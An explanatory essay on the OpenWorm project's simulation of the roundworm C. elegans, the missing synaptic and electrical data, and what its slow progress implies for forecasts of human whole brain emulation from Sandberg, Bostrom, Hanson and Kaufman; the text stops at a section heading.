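# OpenWorm as Evidence About When Whole Brain Emulation Will Arrive

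## What OpenWorm tried to build and how far it got

Whole brain emulation would be software that reproduces the causal workings of a brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody knows when, or whether, it will arrive for human brains, so forecasters look for evidence in smaller ones. The usual test case is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long whose nervous system has 302 neurons. OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, set out to simulate this worm in a computer. Simulating the worm was still an open problem in 2025, according to an essay published that year in the magazine Asterisk. Sceptics treat the delay as a reason to expect human emulation late or never. Whether they are right depends in part on what OpenWorm attempted and produced.

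The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed the worm as a laboratory animal in 1963. According to OpenWorm's history of the field, John White of the same Cambridge laboratory published the worm's connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, in 1986 after thirteen years of work. The adult has only 959 body cells, and because every worm develops in the same pattern, biologists can identify each cell and compare it across animals. No other adult animal had a complete connectome until October 2024, when a consortium published the fruit fly's, with more than 140,000 neurons. A human brain has on the order of a hundred billion. If software needed only a map of connections, the worm should have been an easy first case.

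Press reports often confuse simulations, emulations and uploads. A simulation reproduces only some properties of a system, often for a typical member of a species. For example, a program that makes a generic worm body undulate at the right speed is a simulation of *C. elegans*. An emulation would have to do everything the worm's nervous system makes the worm do, through the same internal processes. The *Asterisk* essay proposes testing this by starting the model and the animal from the same conditions, poking both, and checking whether they keep behaving alike without the error growing. An upload is an emulation built from measurements of one individual, and it keeps what that individual had learned. If a worm had learned to avoid a smell, its upload would avoid it too. White's map could not have supported an upload because it combined parts of five different worms.

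### What the connectome leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect to each other, and the number and type of their contacts. The contacts are either chemical synapses, where one cell releases a transmitter that acts on the next, or gap junctions, through which current passes directly. The connectome does not show synaptic weights, meaning the strength and sign (exciting or inhibiting) of one neuron's effect on another.

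A worm with two neurons is enough to show the consequence. Neuron A responds to a touch on the nose and has one chemical synapse onto neuron B. When B's voltage is above −40 millivolts (mV) the worm backs away; below that it crawls forward. Two currents act on B. A leak through its membrane pulls it towards −50 mV, and the synapse, once the touch has opened it, pulls it towards a voltage E that depends on the receptor: here 0 mV if the synapse excites and −70 mV if it inhibits. B settles where the currents balance:

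V = (g_leak × (−50) + g_syn × E) / (g_leak + g_syn)

Each g is a conductance in nanosiemens (nS), a measure of how easily current flows. The synaptic term has the same form as the one in *DD002* (2026), OpenWorm's specification of its neural model. The numbers below are invented.

| Synapse from A to B | g_syn | g_leak | B settles at | Touched worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excites | 0.1 nS | 0.1 nS | −25 mV | backs away |
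| Inhibits | 0.1 nS | 0.1 nS | −60 mV | crawls forward |
| Excites, but weakly | 0.01 nS | 0.1 nS | −45 mV | crawls forward |
| Excites, but B is leaky | 0.1 nS | 0.9 nS | −45 mV | crawls forward |

All four worms have the same connectome, in which neuron A connects to neuron B. Flipping the sign of the synapse, making it a tenth as strong, or giving B a leakier membrane would each make the worm advance instead of retreat. Because the leakier membrane changes the behavior even when the synapse stays the same, a modeller needs the electrical properties of each cell as well as the synaptic weights.

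Learning adds a further difficulty because it changes both the weights and the neurons' own properties. If many harmless touches weakened the synapse from 0.1 to 0.01 nS, the worm would stop retreating, but its wiring diagram would look the same. Neurons also release neuropeptides and other chemicals that spread to cells they share no synapse with, so a diagram of synapses can't show these interactions. OpenWorm hopes to add this layer from a 2023 dataset of 31,479 peptide-receptor interactions.

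These quantities are hard to measure. Electron microscopy, the main method for mapping connections, works only on sliced tissue. Patch clamping, which measures a living cell's electrical behaviour with an electrode, is accurate but can record from only about three neurons at once.

### From a tweet to a foundation

On 1 January 2010 Giovanni Idili, a software engineer, tweeted a "new year's resolution: simulate the whole C. elegans brain (302 neurons)!" He addressed it to the Whole Brain Catalog, a project for pooling brain data. Stephen Larson, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, who worked on the catalog, took up the idea and pitched it in a five-minute talk that August. Early in 2011 Larson asked for volunteers, and Idili answered. On a call with Idili's colleague Matteo Cantarelli, they agreed to start a project, and Larson proposed the name OpenWorm. Within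 weeks they had recruited Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin, who had already built a simulated worm called CyberElegans in Russia.

OpenWorm raised 121,000 US dollars on Kickstarter in 2014 and incorporated as a non-profit foundation in 2016, but it remained a volunteer effort. The project's overview paper, *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018), reported more than 90 contributors in 16 countries and no central source of funding.

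### The neurons, the body and the join between them

The neural half of the simulation is c302, a program that generates network models of the worm's neurons and muscles (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018). It lets the user choose which cells to include and how much detail to give them, because nobody had established how much detail worm behaviour requires. At the simplest level, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they cross a threshold. At OpenWorm's current default level, each neuron is a single sphere whose voltage follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard account of how ions flow through channels in a cell membrane. Its synapses transmit continuously, because worm neurons generally pass on smooth changes in voltage rather than firing spikes as human neurons do. The most detailed level adds the shapes of the cells' branches.

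OpenWorm's modellers have measurements mostly of the worm's anatomy: the connections, the number of contacts, the positions of the cell bodies and the transmitter each neuron releases. For the electrical behaviour, they rely largely on borrowed or assumed values. All 302 neurons share four types of ion channel taken from a model of the worm's muscle, because recordings from neurons were scarce. Every chemical synapse has the same conductance, 0.09 nS. The modellers infer each synapse's sign from its transmitter. By default, c302 treats a synapse as inhibitory if the sending neuron releases GABA, and as excitatory otherwise.

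The best-documented demonstration of c302 is a circuit for crawling forwards, with 39 neurons and the body wall muscles. Gleeson and colleagues gave all its synapses equal weight. They also set aside the GABA rule, letting the same motor neurons excite one group of cells and inhibit another. They described these signs as preliminary assumptions that needed experimental checks. By hand, they supplied a steady current that kept the command neurons active, periodic pulses that drove the first motor neurons in the chain, and further pulses that drove the head muscles directly. They added links between neighbouring motor neurons to stand in for the worm's sense of its own bending. Over five simulated seconds, waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm.

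The result shows how a rhythm can pass along a body. It explains little about where the worm's rhythm comes from or why the worm sometimes crawls and sometimes turns, because the modellers built in both the rhythm and the decision to move.

Some parameter values came from fitting. In 2018 Larson told an audience in London that contributors had used machine learning to search for parameters that would produce forward crawling, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *OpenWorm* (2018). That is a reasonable way to fill a gap in the data, but if a model is tuned until it crawls, its crawling is not evidence that the tuned values match the worm's. Such evidence would have to come from the model correctly predicting something other than crawling.

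The body is the stronger half of the simulation. Sibernetic, the program for body and fluid, represents the worm and its surroundings as about 100,000 particles. Roughly half are liquid and fill the body cavity, some 40,000 are elastic and form the body wall, and the rest mark the surfaces of the environment. The program moves them in steps of 20 millionths of a second, correcting the pressure at each step so that the liquid does not compress. Muscles are groups of elastic bonds that stiffen when activated, and their maximum force is within the measured range. Palyanov and Khayrulin (2026), in *DD003*, give a crawling speed of 0.13 to 0.15 millimetres per second, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in real worms, and a swimming rhythm of 1.76 to 1.83 cycles per second, compared with a measured 1.74. But Sibernetic takes muscle activity as an input, so these figures show that the body moves properly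 when its muscles receive a suitable rhythm and do not test the nervous system.

c302 calculates the calcium level in each muscle cell, and Sibernetic converts it into the force that bends the body, but no signal returns from the body to the neurons. In 2018 Sarma and colleagues were developing the reverse connection, in which pressure on the skin would activate sensory neurons. Their first target behaviour was tap withdrawal, in which a worm crawling forwards backs up after someone taps its dish.

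### Progress from 2015 to 2026

In January 2015, after a contributor had used the project's material to steer a Lego robot, Larson said in CNN's *Scientists upload a worm's mind into a Lego robot* that the project was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to its goal. He also said that the model left out a lot and rested on many assumptions, and the reporter added that the team had narrowed its work to about a third of the neurons. The percentage is an impression with no stated scale, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate from it. The project did have a clear goal, which was a complete worm with the right physics and the right cells in the right places.

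Three years later the connectome in c302 could drive the body in Sibernetic, but Sarma and colleagues judged the level of detail "inadequate for biological research". The model mainly lacked realistic ion channels, and they had found patch-clamp data for only a small minority of the worm's channels. The difficulty extended beyond OpenWorm. That January, White and Larson helped organise a Royal Society scientific meeting, *Connectome to behaviour* (2018), whose announcement called predicting the worm's behaviour from its wiring diagram "an enduring challenge".

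OpenWorm is still active. Its news page lists an updated version of the simulation software, models of two individual neurons converted for use in the worm, an experiment in using language models to check worm models, and a toolbox that combines newer connectome datasets. The inventory at the start of its long February 2026 work plan is the best guide to the state of the simulation at that time. OpenWorm (2026) counted 302 identical neurons, 95 muscles, one connection from nerves to body, and no organ systems. Other OpenWorm documentation lists identical neurons as a shortcoming of the 2014 prototype.

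The same inventory describes the simulated movement as validated, with speed, body curvature and wave frequency within 15 per cent of recordings from real worms. This claim deserves some caution because the run it describes lasts only 15 milliseconds. A real worm takes more than a second to complete one crawling wave, so the run covers about one per cent of a cycle at most and cannot by itself establish a frequency. OpenWorm also says that it lacks automated validation, that its movement-analysis software is broken, and that several of the scripts needed for the comparison have yet to be written. Longer runs are possible, as the project has published a film of five simulated seconds, and the published figures for Sibernetic's body are more solid than the claim about the 15-millisecond run.

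The simulated worm can bend, crawl and swim at about the right speed when its muscles get the right signals, and a simplified circuit can pass those signals down its body. It cannot feel a tap and back away. It does not look for food, and it cannot learn to because its weights are fixed. OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions* answers "Yes!" to whether the project simulates feeding, mating, escape and egg-laying as well as crawling, but then lists only crawling as running today. OpenWorm set target dates of September 2026 for distinct types of neuron, December 2026 for touch and neuropeptides, and June 2027 for the first organs, though touch was already the next goal in 2018.

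### Whether OpenWorm promised an emulation

Almost from the start, OpenWorm's stated goals differed from the whole brain simulation in Idili's tweet, which a reader could fairly take as a promise of emulation. In an early comment on the forum post *Whole Brain Emulation*, Larson said the project's first goal was to join a model of the neurons to a model of the body, so that the body's movement could be used to check the neuron model. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) stated the aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The current slogan is "the world's first virtual organism", and the plan covers the gut and the egg-laying muscles as well as the nervous system.

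OpenWorm's builders chose a level of detail suited to a general biological model. Sarma and colleagues held that such a model need contain no more detail than the models biologists have already published. That rule is sensible for a tool that gathers existing knowledge, but an emulation that followed it would fail, because published models lack the synaptic weights and cell properties it needs.

Even so, the two ambitions are closer than they first look. OpenWorm wants the worm's overall behaviour to emerge from the behaviour of its cells, and a model that achieved this for everything worms do would come close to an emulation of a typical worm. It would still not be an upload, because an upload needs the one set of parameters that belonged to a particular animal. OpenWorm expects many different sets to produce a convincing worm and wants to find the whole family of them.

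## What the 2008 roadmap and The Age of Em predicted

In 2008, before OpenWorm existed, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University published *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that identified simulating a typical animal as one step towards emulating a human brain. The roadmap, which shares its title with the later forum post, grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The economist Robin Hanson took part in the workshop, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the society that emulated people might form. OpenWorm's slow progress is a reason to doubt such forecasts only if it undermines one of their assumptions.

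### The worm's place on the roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom divided whole brain emulation into three capabilities. Scanning means preparing a brain, cutting it into manageable pieces and imaging all of it in enough detail to show whatever affects its function. Interpretation means tracing the cells through the images, finding the synapses, identifying cell types and estimating parameters such as synaptic weights. Simulation means running the resulting model on a fast enough computer, with a body and an environment to act in.

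Sandberg and Bostrom's milestones include an "organism simulation", which combines the nervous system, body and surroundings using what biologists know about the species. They did not count this as a true emulation because it doesn't copy a particular individual. Emulating *C. elegans* or a similar animal is a separate, harder milestone. It would require a complete inventory of the nervous system, meaning the connectome plus the electrical properties of the cells and synapses, and a pipeline that turns a piece of tissue into a running model with little human help. The later milestones are emulations of a snail or an insect, then a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and a person. For the snail or insect, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested testing memory by training the animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation responds as trained.

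OpenWorm is an attempt at the organism simulation. Complete success would have shown that modellers can build a working simulated animal from facts about its species, but not that anyone can read one animal's synaptic weights from its tissue, which human emulation requires. The roadmap uses its terms more loosely in its ranking of success levels, which includes a "species generic brain emulation" with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species. A finished OpenWorm might behave well enough to qualify, but the lower levels start from a scan of a brain, and OpenWorm starts from pooled data.

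Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that snails or fruit flies might be better subjects than the worm. They noted that detailed electrophysiological data on the worm were still missing, probably because its neurons are so small, and wrote that the first emulated animal might be a more complex invertebrate. Some researchers now expect roughly that. According to the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, scientists estimate that full emulations of the fruit fly and the zebrafish could take three to eight years. Others still want to begin with the worm. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) proposed it as the first animal to model from its molecules up, using several kinds of experiment on the same animal and data from many animals. They also called for the inventory that the 2008 roadmap had listed as missing.

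### Where the dates came from

The roadmap's milestones have no dates, so worm emulation is not behind its schedule. Sandberg and Bostrom did estimate when the hardware for a human emulation would be available. They listed eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum physics. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought emulation would need detail somewhere between levels 4 and 6. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many operations per second emulating a human brain would take, then extended past trends in computing to find when $1 million would buy that much computing power.

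At level 5, electrophysiology, the model tracks ion channels, currents and voltages in small sections of each cell, called compartments. OpenWorm's c302 does this too, though by default it treats each neuron as a single compartment. For a human brain, the estimate is:

10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations per update × 10⁴ updates per second = 10²² operations per second

Sandberg and Bostrom used two trends. Judging by the price of supercomputers, the power a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 3.7 years. For ordinary commodity computers, this took 6.4 years. On the faster trend, $1 million would buy 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008, and on the slower trend it would do so in 2023. Electrophysiology needs ten million times more, which is seven tenfold steps:

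- Faster trend: 2008 + (7 × 3.7) ≈ 2034
- Slower trend: 2023 + (7 × 6.4) ≈ 2068

Their own table gives 2033 and 2068, and the small difference is due to rounding. A project with $1 billion could buy a thousand times as much computing, which brings the dates forward by about 11 years on the faster trend and 19 on the slower. The table below applies that adjustment to the three levels that most participants favoured.

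| Level of detail | Operations per second | Affordable at $1 million (faster or slower trend) | Affordable at $1 billion (faster or slower trend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 | 2008 or 2023 |
| 5: ion channels, currents and voltages | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 | 2022 or 2049 |
| 6: concentrations of transmitters and other chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 | 2033 or 2068 |

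*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concluded that human emulation should be feasible before the middle of the century, provided that level 5 is detailed enough. That follows only if computing improves on the faster trend or the project has close to the larger budget, since a $1 million project on the slower trend would have to wait until 2068. These dates are all the earliest that adequate hardware would be available, and they exclude the time needed to scan a brain and to learn how to turn the scan into a model.

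OpenWorm's difficulties are no evidence about when a computer fast enough to emulate a human brain will exist, because one fast enough for a worm existed before the project began. Scaling the level 5 figure down from a hundred billion neurons to the worm's 302 gives about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second. Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, reached 1.7 × 10¹⁵ in May 2008.

The worm could still affect the predicted dates indirectly, by showing that emulation needs more detail. If a human emulation had to track neuropeptides and other spreading chemicals throughout the brain, level 5 might not be enough. Moving to level 6 adds 11 years on the faster trend or 19 on the slower one.

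### Which capability would arrive last

Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and funding for large automated scanning facilities were the factors most likely to hold back large-scale simulations. They thought computational neuroscience needed only "relatively business-as-usual development", although they also called for a research push on inferring the functional properties of neurons and synapses. They saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately.

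The worm's record doesn't fit that ordering well. Biologists have had its connectome since 1986, and computing power is ample. Yet nobody has emulated the worm, because the measurements needed to connect its wiring to its behaviour are missing. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, reports that no validated working model of any brain exists, "not even for simple organisms with a few hundred neurons". It considers building and validating models the main challenge now that several connectomes are available.

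Elsewhere in the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom came closer to anticipating this. They observed that the mass market pays for better computers, while few researchers work on measuring function from images or estimating parameters, and that progress in those two areas was therefore the hardest to forecast. They also expected money to help less with gaps in neuroscientific understanding than with microscopes or processors, which a funder can buy more of. If those gaps delay human emulation, a billion-dollar budget will save less time than the table suggests.

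The worm's missing data don't clearly belong in that category. Recording from 302 tiny neurons is laborious, but much of the work is measurement, which funders can pay for.

Six years later, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) added dates for scanning and neuroscience. The model simulates 100,000 futures, and in each one emulation arrives when the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. For each future, it draws a level of detail, usually close to electrophysiology, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also draws a curve for the future price of computing, fitted to a random sample of historical data. The hardware is ready when the budget buys enough computing power. Serious work on scanning starts within 30 years and typically takes about a decade. The time needed for the neuroscience varies much more widely, with a standard deviation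 of 30 years.

Among the futures in which emulation arrives, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 per cent came before 2040. Hardware was the last piece in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. These results depend heavily on the computing data. A different set of historical prices moved the median to 2059 and made neuroscience the most common bottleneck, at 51 per cent. Replacing the curve, which levels off, with a steady exponential moved the median to 2115, because the exponential missed the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg acknowledged that the inputs were "the author's own guesses".

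The worm bears most directly on the guess about neuroscience. Sandberg thought there was probably no way to estimate progress on interpreting scans, since nobody would know which past projects it resembled until too late. The worm provides at least one example, because by 2025 its wiring diagram had been available for 39 years and nobody had successfully interpreted it. If researchers were trying throughout, that is a reason to lengthen the neuroscience delay in the model. The median arrival date would then move by less than the added delay, because in many futures the neuroscience could take years longer and still finish before the hardware.

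### Hanson's century

*The Age of Em* is mainly about how emulated human minds, which Hanson calls ems, would live if they were cheap to make. He uses standard economics and other sciences to work this out. He expects ems "sometime in the next century or so". In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science journalist Horgan, he said that ems require cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how each kind of brain cell processes signals, and that none of these technologies was good enough yet. He also said that a possible future deserves a book if it has at least a one per cent chance of happening.

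In a talk named after his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that the date of whole brain emulation depends on how deep into the brain's structure the models must go, but that even the worst case looks like a century or so. His estimate does not add much independent support to the earlier forecasts, because he attended the 2007 workshop and Sandberg thanked him for encouraging the 2014 model.

In the same talk, Hanson expected other forms of artificial intelligence to take longer. AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field typically told him that it had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level ability in 20 years. At that rate, getting all the way there would take two to four centuries. Progress since then has made that rate look far too slow, so extrapolating from how far along a field seems to be can mislead.

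Hanson does not mention OpenWorm in the book's chapter summaries or in the interview. But in May 2014, hours before OpenWorm's Kickstarter campaign closed, a forum user started the discussion *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, arguing that Hanson's reasoning favoured donating. In the book, Hanson argues that the kind of transition depends on which technology comes last. People will see ems coming and the change will be broad if computers come last, but ems will arrive unexpectedly and the change will be narrow if cell models do. He therefore recommends speeding up cell modelling. Larson joined the discussion and agreed that the subject had "not had enough focus, either academically or industrially".

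Hanson's central technical premise is that engineers need to know only how each type of cell processes signals, not how the brain works at a higher level. OpenWorm has barely tested this. Its simulated neurons were still identical in early 2026, so it lacked the cell models that Hanson's method requires. Researchers have long complained that data are scarce. The blog post *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* includes a warning from David Hall of the reference site WormAtlas, passed on by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, another participant in the 2007 workshop. Hall advised against spending time simulating the worm from existing datasets, because so little was known about how its neurons and synapses function.

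The premise also requires a lot from the scan. A model of a cell type might supply the leakiness of a membrane or the usual sign of a synapse, but not how far learning has weakened a particular synapse in a particular animal. Researchers would have to infer that synapse's strength from its visible structure or chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom made this a separate milestone, called a demonstration of function deduction. OpenWorm has not attempted it, since c302 gives every chemical synapse the same conductance.

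### Whether slow progress would be visible in advance

Sandberg and Hanson both had reasons to think progress might look poor until late. Sandberg wrote that if neuroscience is the last piece to arrive, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period in which society believed the field was going nowhere. If hardware comes last, there should be plenty of warning, because working emulations of smaller animals would appear first. In an exchange on Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, Hanson agreed with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the quality of an emulation would jump at a sharp threshold as the technology improved.

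If they are right, we can't tell from a worm model that barely works whether success is decades away or fairly close. That weakens the sceptics' argument, but it is no reason to expect success soon, and on its own it could excuse any length of failure. Progress on the intermediate steps would be more informative. For example, experimenters could try to predict the strength of a worm's synapses from images and check the predictions against recordings. Sandberg and Bostrom also proposed testing reconstruction methods on artificial brain data, where the true network is known. Carboncopies is now generating synthetic data for a public challenge of this kind.

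## Estimating the arrival of human emulation from the worm's slow progress

The 2008 roadmap and Hanson's forecasts were based on the technologies that emulation needs. In October 2011 the blogger Jeff Kaufman based his estimate on the record of worm research instead. Biologists had known the worm's wiring for 25 years, and Kaufman reckoned that computers had been able to simulate 302 neurons for at least that long. He was optimistic about finding a successful simulation but found none. In the forum post *Whole Brain Emulation*, he concluded that human emulation was "a very long way out, probably hundreds of years".

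### Worm projects before OpenWorm

Kaufman found three projects that had tried to simulate the whole worm. NemaSys, at the University of Oregon in the late 1990s, planned to include the body, every neuron and synapse, and a full set of senses. Its researchers published papers on how worms steer towards chemicals, but none on the complete simulation, and Kaufman could not tell whether anyone had funded it. The Perfect *C. elegans* Project, with members at Sony, Keio University and the University of Maryland, released an initial report in 1998 while its simulation was still unfinished, and Kaufman found nothing later from the project.

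Hiroshima University's Virtual *C. elegans* project, from about 2004, got furthest. Its builders simulated a poke on the worm's head, and the simulated worm backed away. They had no measurements of the synaptic weights, so they searched for weights that produced the retreat using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates. Kaufman called this step "kind of cheating" in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, the blog version of his survey. As with OpenWorm's fitted parameters, the retreat is no evidence that real worms have the same weights.

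Kaufman listed 16 researchers, including some from groups that had modelled only parts of the worm, and noticed that they tended to try for a while and then move on. One commenter doubted that all of them had attempted emulation, because the Oregon papers and one from Rome seemed to ignore the connectome and treat the brain as a black box. Kaufman conceded that this might be true of the Rome paper, but replied that the Oregon group had said it would base each of the 302 neurons on anatomical and physiological data. The disagreement affects how much the survey shows, since a long wait is evidence of difficulty only if people were trying for most of it.

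### Turning the worm's years into a forecast

When readers asked where "hundreds of years" came from, Kaufman gave them a sum. The worm had taken 25 years so far and might take another ten. He guessed that simulating it required about a hundredth of the discovery and innovation needed for a person. Early successes would attract more researchers, which might speed up the work tenfold:

100 × (25 + 10) / 10 = 350 years

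The blog post, published four days after the survey, kept the reasoning but counted only the 15 years or so in which people had been working on simulations, instead of the 25 since the connectome:

100 × (15 + 10) / 10 = 250 years

Counting from 2011, that gives 2261. Kaufman concluded more modestly that there were "huge uncertainties" and that he did not expect anyone to be uploaded this century. He later described this as walking back his earlier claim of hundreds of years.

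The table below changes one guess at a time in the blog version.

| Change | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 × (15 + 10) / 10 | 250 years |
| Count from the 1986 connectome | 100 × (25 + 10) / 10 | 350 years |
| The worm needs 30 more years | 100 × (15 + 30) / 10 | 450 years |
| A person is 10 times as hard as a worm | 10 × (15 + 10) / 10 | 25 years |
| A person is 1,000 times as hard | 1,000 × (15 + 10) / 10 | 2,500 years |
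| Success brings no extra effort | 100 × (15 + 10) / 1 | 2,500 years |
| Success speeds up the work 100 times | 100 × (15 + 10) / 100 | 25 years |

Kaufman's estimate depends mainly on two guesses, how much harder a person is to emulate than a worm and how much faster the work would go, and he had no data on either. The one number taken from the worm's history has a fairly small effect. Together, the two guesses mean that each extra year spent on the worm adds ten years to the human estimate. A commenter found it odd that learning "no worm yet, but maybe in ten years" should move human uploads by centuries, and argued that an estimate so sensitive to small changes must be very uncertain.

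Kaufman's claim about this century is more robust than his calculations. If emulating the worm takes 25 years in total, the claim holds provided that emulating a human takes more than about 3.6 times as long.

Neuroscientists' forecasts imply a lower ratio than Kaufman's. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists, whose median dates for the first emulation were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. If work on simulating the worm began around 1996, as Kaufman's 15 years imply, the worm would take 49 years and the human 129, or 2.6 times as long, compared with ten times in Kaufman's calculation. The survey's human date still falls after 2100 because its respondents expect the worm so much later than Kaufman did. They were guessing too, and only about one in 13 of the people invited took part.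 Their median answers gave human emulation a 10 per cent chance by 2075 and a 90 per cent chance by 2200.

Kaufman left computing and scanning out of his estimate because he thought both were improving quickly on their own. He was right about scanning. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) estimates that mapping one neuron cost $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, partly because AI now does much of the tracing. It is less clear whether he was right about computing. Kaufman calculated that the fastest computers of 2011 needed to become a million times faster, which meant 20 doublings, or 30 years at one doubling every 18 months. He doubted that the trend would last, and by 2014 he thought it had already weakened.

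### Genomes, rockets and a colony on Mars

One commenter objected to the calculation by citing the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA. The commenter suggested that about 90 per cent of the work there had gone into developing methods, so the slow early pace was a poor guide to when the project would finish. Kaufman replied that his factor of 100 already referred to methods, not brain size. He thought about 99 per cent of the methods needed for a human would still have to be developed after the worm was finished. Worms are transparent, and thin enough for chemicals to reach every cell at once. Their inputs and outputs are few enough to describe fully, their wiring stays fixed, and they do not learn very much. These are good reasons to expect a human to be harder to emulate, but they do not show how much harder, and Kaufman agreed that the evidence was not strong.

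Another commenter thought that most of the difficulty was in modeling individual cells, regardless of how many neurons a brain has. If so, nobody will emulate a worm until emulating larger brains is nearly possible, and Kaufman's factor of 100 should be much closer to one. The gaps in OpenWorm's model fit this view fairly well, since they mostly concern ion channels and synapses. But a human brain has many more types of cell to model.

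The argument resumed in 2021, when someone wrote in a new forum post that little had changed. One participant compared emulating the worm to landing a rocket upright. An airliner first landed automatically in 1964, but SpaceX did not land a rocket upright after launching a payload until 2015. The participant asked whether anyone would have concluded that such a landing was centuries away if a poorly funded laboratory had promised one by 1980 and failed. Another reader noted that an experimental rocket, the DC-X, had landed upright in 1993 on a budget of about $60 million. Kaufman replied that he had used the worm to predict something much harder, so the right comparison was using progress on rocket landings to predict a self-sustaining colony on Mars.

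Kaufman was right about the structure of his argument, but the reply doesn't justify the multiplication. If landing rockets took decades mainly because few people funded the attempt, then a Mars forecast that multiplied those decades would multiply the delay caused by lack of funding as well as the delay caused by technical difficulty.

The participant then asked Kaufman whether, if someone convincingly emulated worms in 2042, he would still feel safe in saying that human emulation was 58 years away. Kaufman said that he would expect it to take at least that long, and that needing more than 40 years for the worm would make him more pessimistic about humans. He added that in 2011 he had expected a worm by about 2021, and that this was "nowhere near on track". The neuroscientist David Dalrymple, who was trying to upload a worm in 2011, had been even more confident of early success. But Kaufman's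 2011 forecast was for a "nematode simulation", while in 2021 he had in mind a full upload that keeps what the worm has learned, which is a harder target. He had also stopped relying on his earlier calculation, which for a worm in 2042 would put human emulation 460 years after 2011.

Kaufman's critic argued that any such extrapolation was close to meaningless while the tools were so poor, like trying in 1860 to predict New York's subway tunnels, before the heavy industry to dig them existed. When Kaufman asked for a better method, the critic proposed checking whether laboratories had demonstrated the basic techniques, whether the developer would gain more than the technology cost, whether regulation would slow it, and whether it had a large market. Uploading a worm does badly on these tests because nobody stands to make money from it. Uploading people could do well once someone had shown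 that it worked on a small piece of brain tissue. By this method, the worm's delay is only weak evidence about humans. The method gives no date, however, and the critic admitted that it can't be used to predict true breakthroughs.

The 2021 exchange also included the argument, similar to one Sandberg and Hanson had made, that progress would come suddenly after a long flat stretch. In 2011 a commenter had described a hypothetical case that would be more troubling than a flat record, in which a worm emulation had worked for a decade but nobody had managed to emulate a snail. That delay would directly measure the gap between one brain and the next, which Kaufman had to guess.

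### Whether the worm is a fair test

Kaufman's reasoning also assumes that an animal with fewer neurons is easier to emulate. He asked Kenneth Hayworth about this, who thought that a well-studied piece of mammalian brain, such as the retina, might be far easier than the worm. Biologists already had good models of what the retina does, so they could check a model built from its wiring. They also knew visible signs of whether a retinal synapse excites or inhibits, but for many of the worm's synapses they did not know which it was. Hayworth expected similar signs to emerge elsewhere in the brain once laboratories routinely combined large-scale electron microscopy with recordings of activity.

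Stephen Larson of OpenWorm challenged him to name any part of a mammalian brain known in a fraction of the detail available for the worm. Nobody had a connectome of the retina, and biologists still argued about its cell types. Calcium imaging, which records neural activity by making neurons glow as calcium enters them, was far easier in worms. Producing a particular mutant mouse took months, while a researcher could switch off a gene in a worm by feeding the worm the right RNA. Larson also rejected the advice not to simulate the worm from existing data. Modellers who don't yet know whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory can leave a place for that information and fill it in later, and the model makes such gaps easier to see.

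The two men were partly discussing different tests. Modelling a retina would show whether modellers can work out function from structure, and they could check their results against known answers, but a retina does not move around or choose what to do. Modelling a worm tests the whole chain from wiring to behaviour.

Later work supports Hayworth's suspicion that a small nervous system can be difficult to work with. Researchers have recorded about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain at once, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but only about half of the worm's neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, explains that the worm figure is for immobilised worms and drops below a third when they can move. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current algorithm can follow. Schons makes this point in reply to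 critics who cite the lack of a worm emulation, and expects human emulation to arrive "likely in the next few decades".

The fruit fly gives another reason to doubt that a nervous system with fewer neurons is easier to emulate. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole adult fly brain that treats its neurons as very simple units. It could still predict which neurons respond to certain stimuli and identify pathways for feeding and grooming, according to the forum post *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* (2026). One reader of that post suggested that in a nervous system of a few hundred cells each neuron has its own role and the model must get every one right, while in a larger brain neurons are more interchangeable and the wiring matters more. Another replied that large brains average out random errors, but not an error repeated in every cell. For example, a small dose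 of LSD changes signalling only slightly at each synapse but has a huge effect overall.

If the first reader is right, researchers could emulate larger brains before the worm's, and Kaufman's estimate would overstate the wait for human emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless recommend starting with the worm, the zebrafish larva and the fly, because researchers can hope to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual only in small animals.

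### The Lego robot and the trained-worm test

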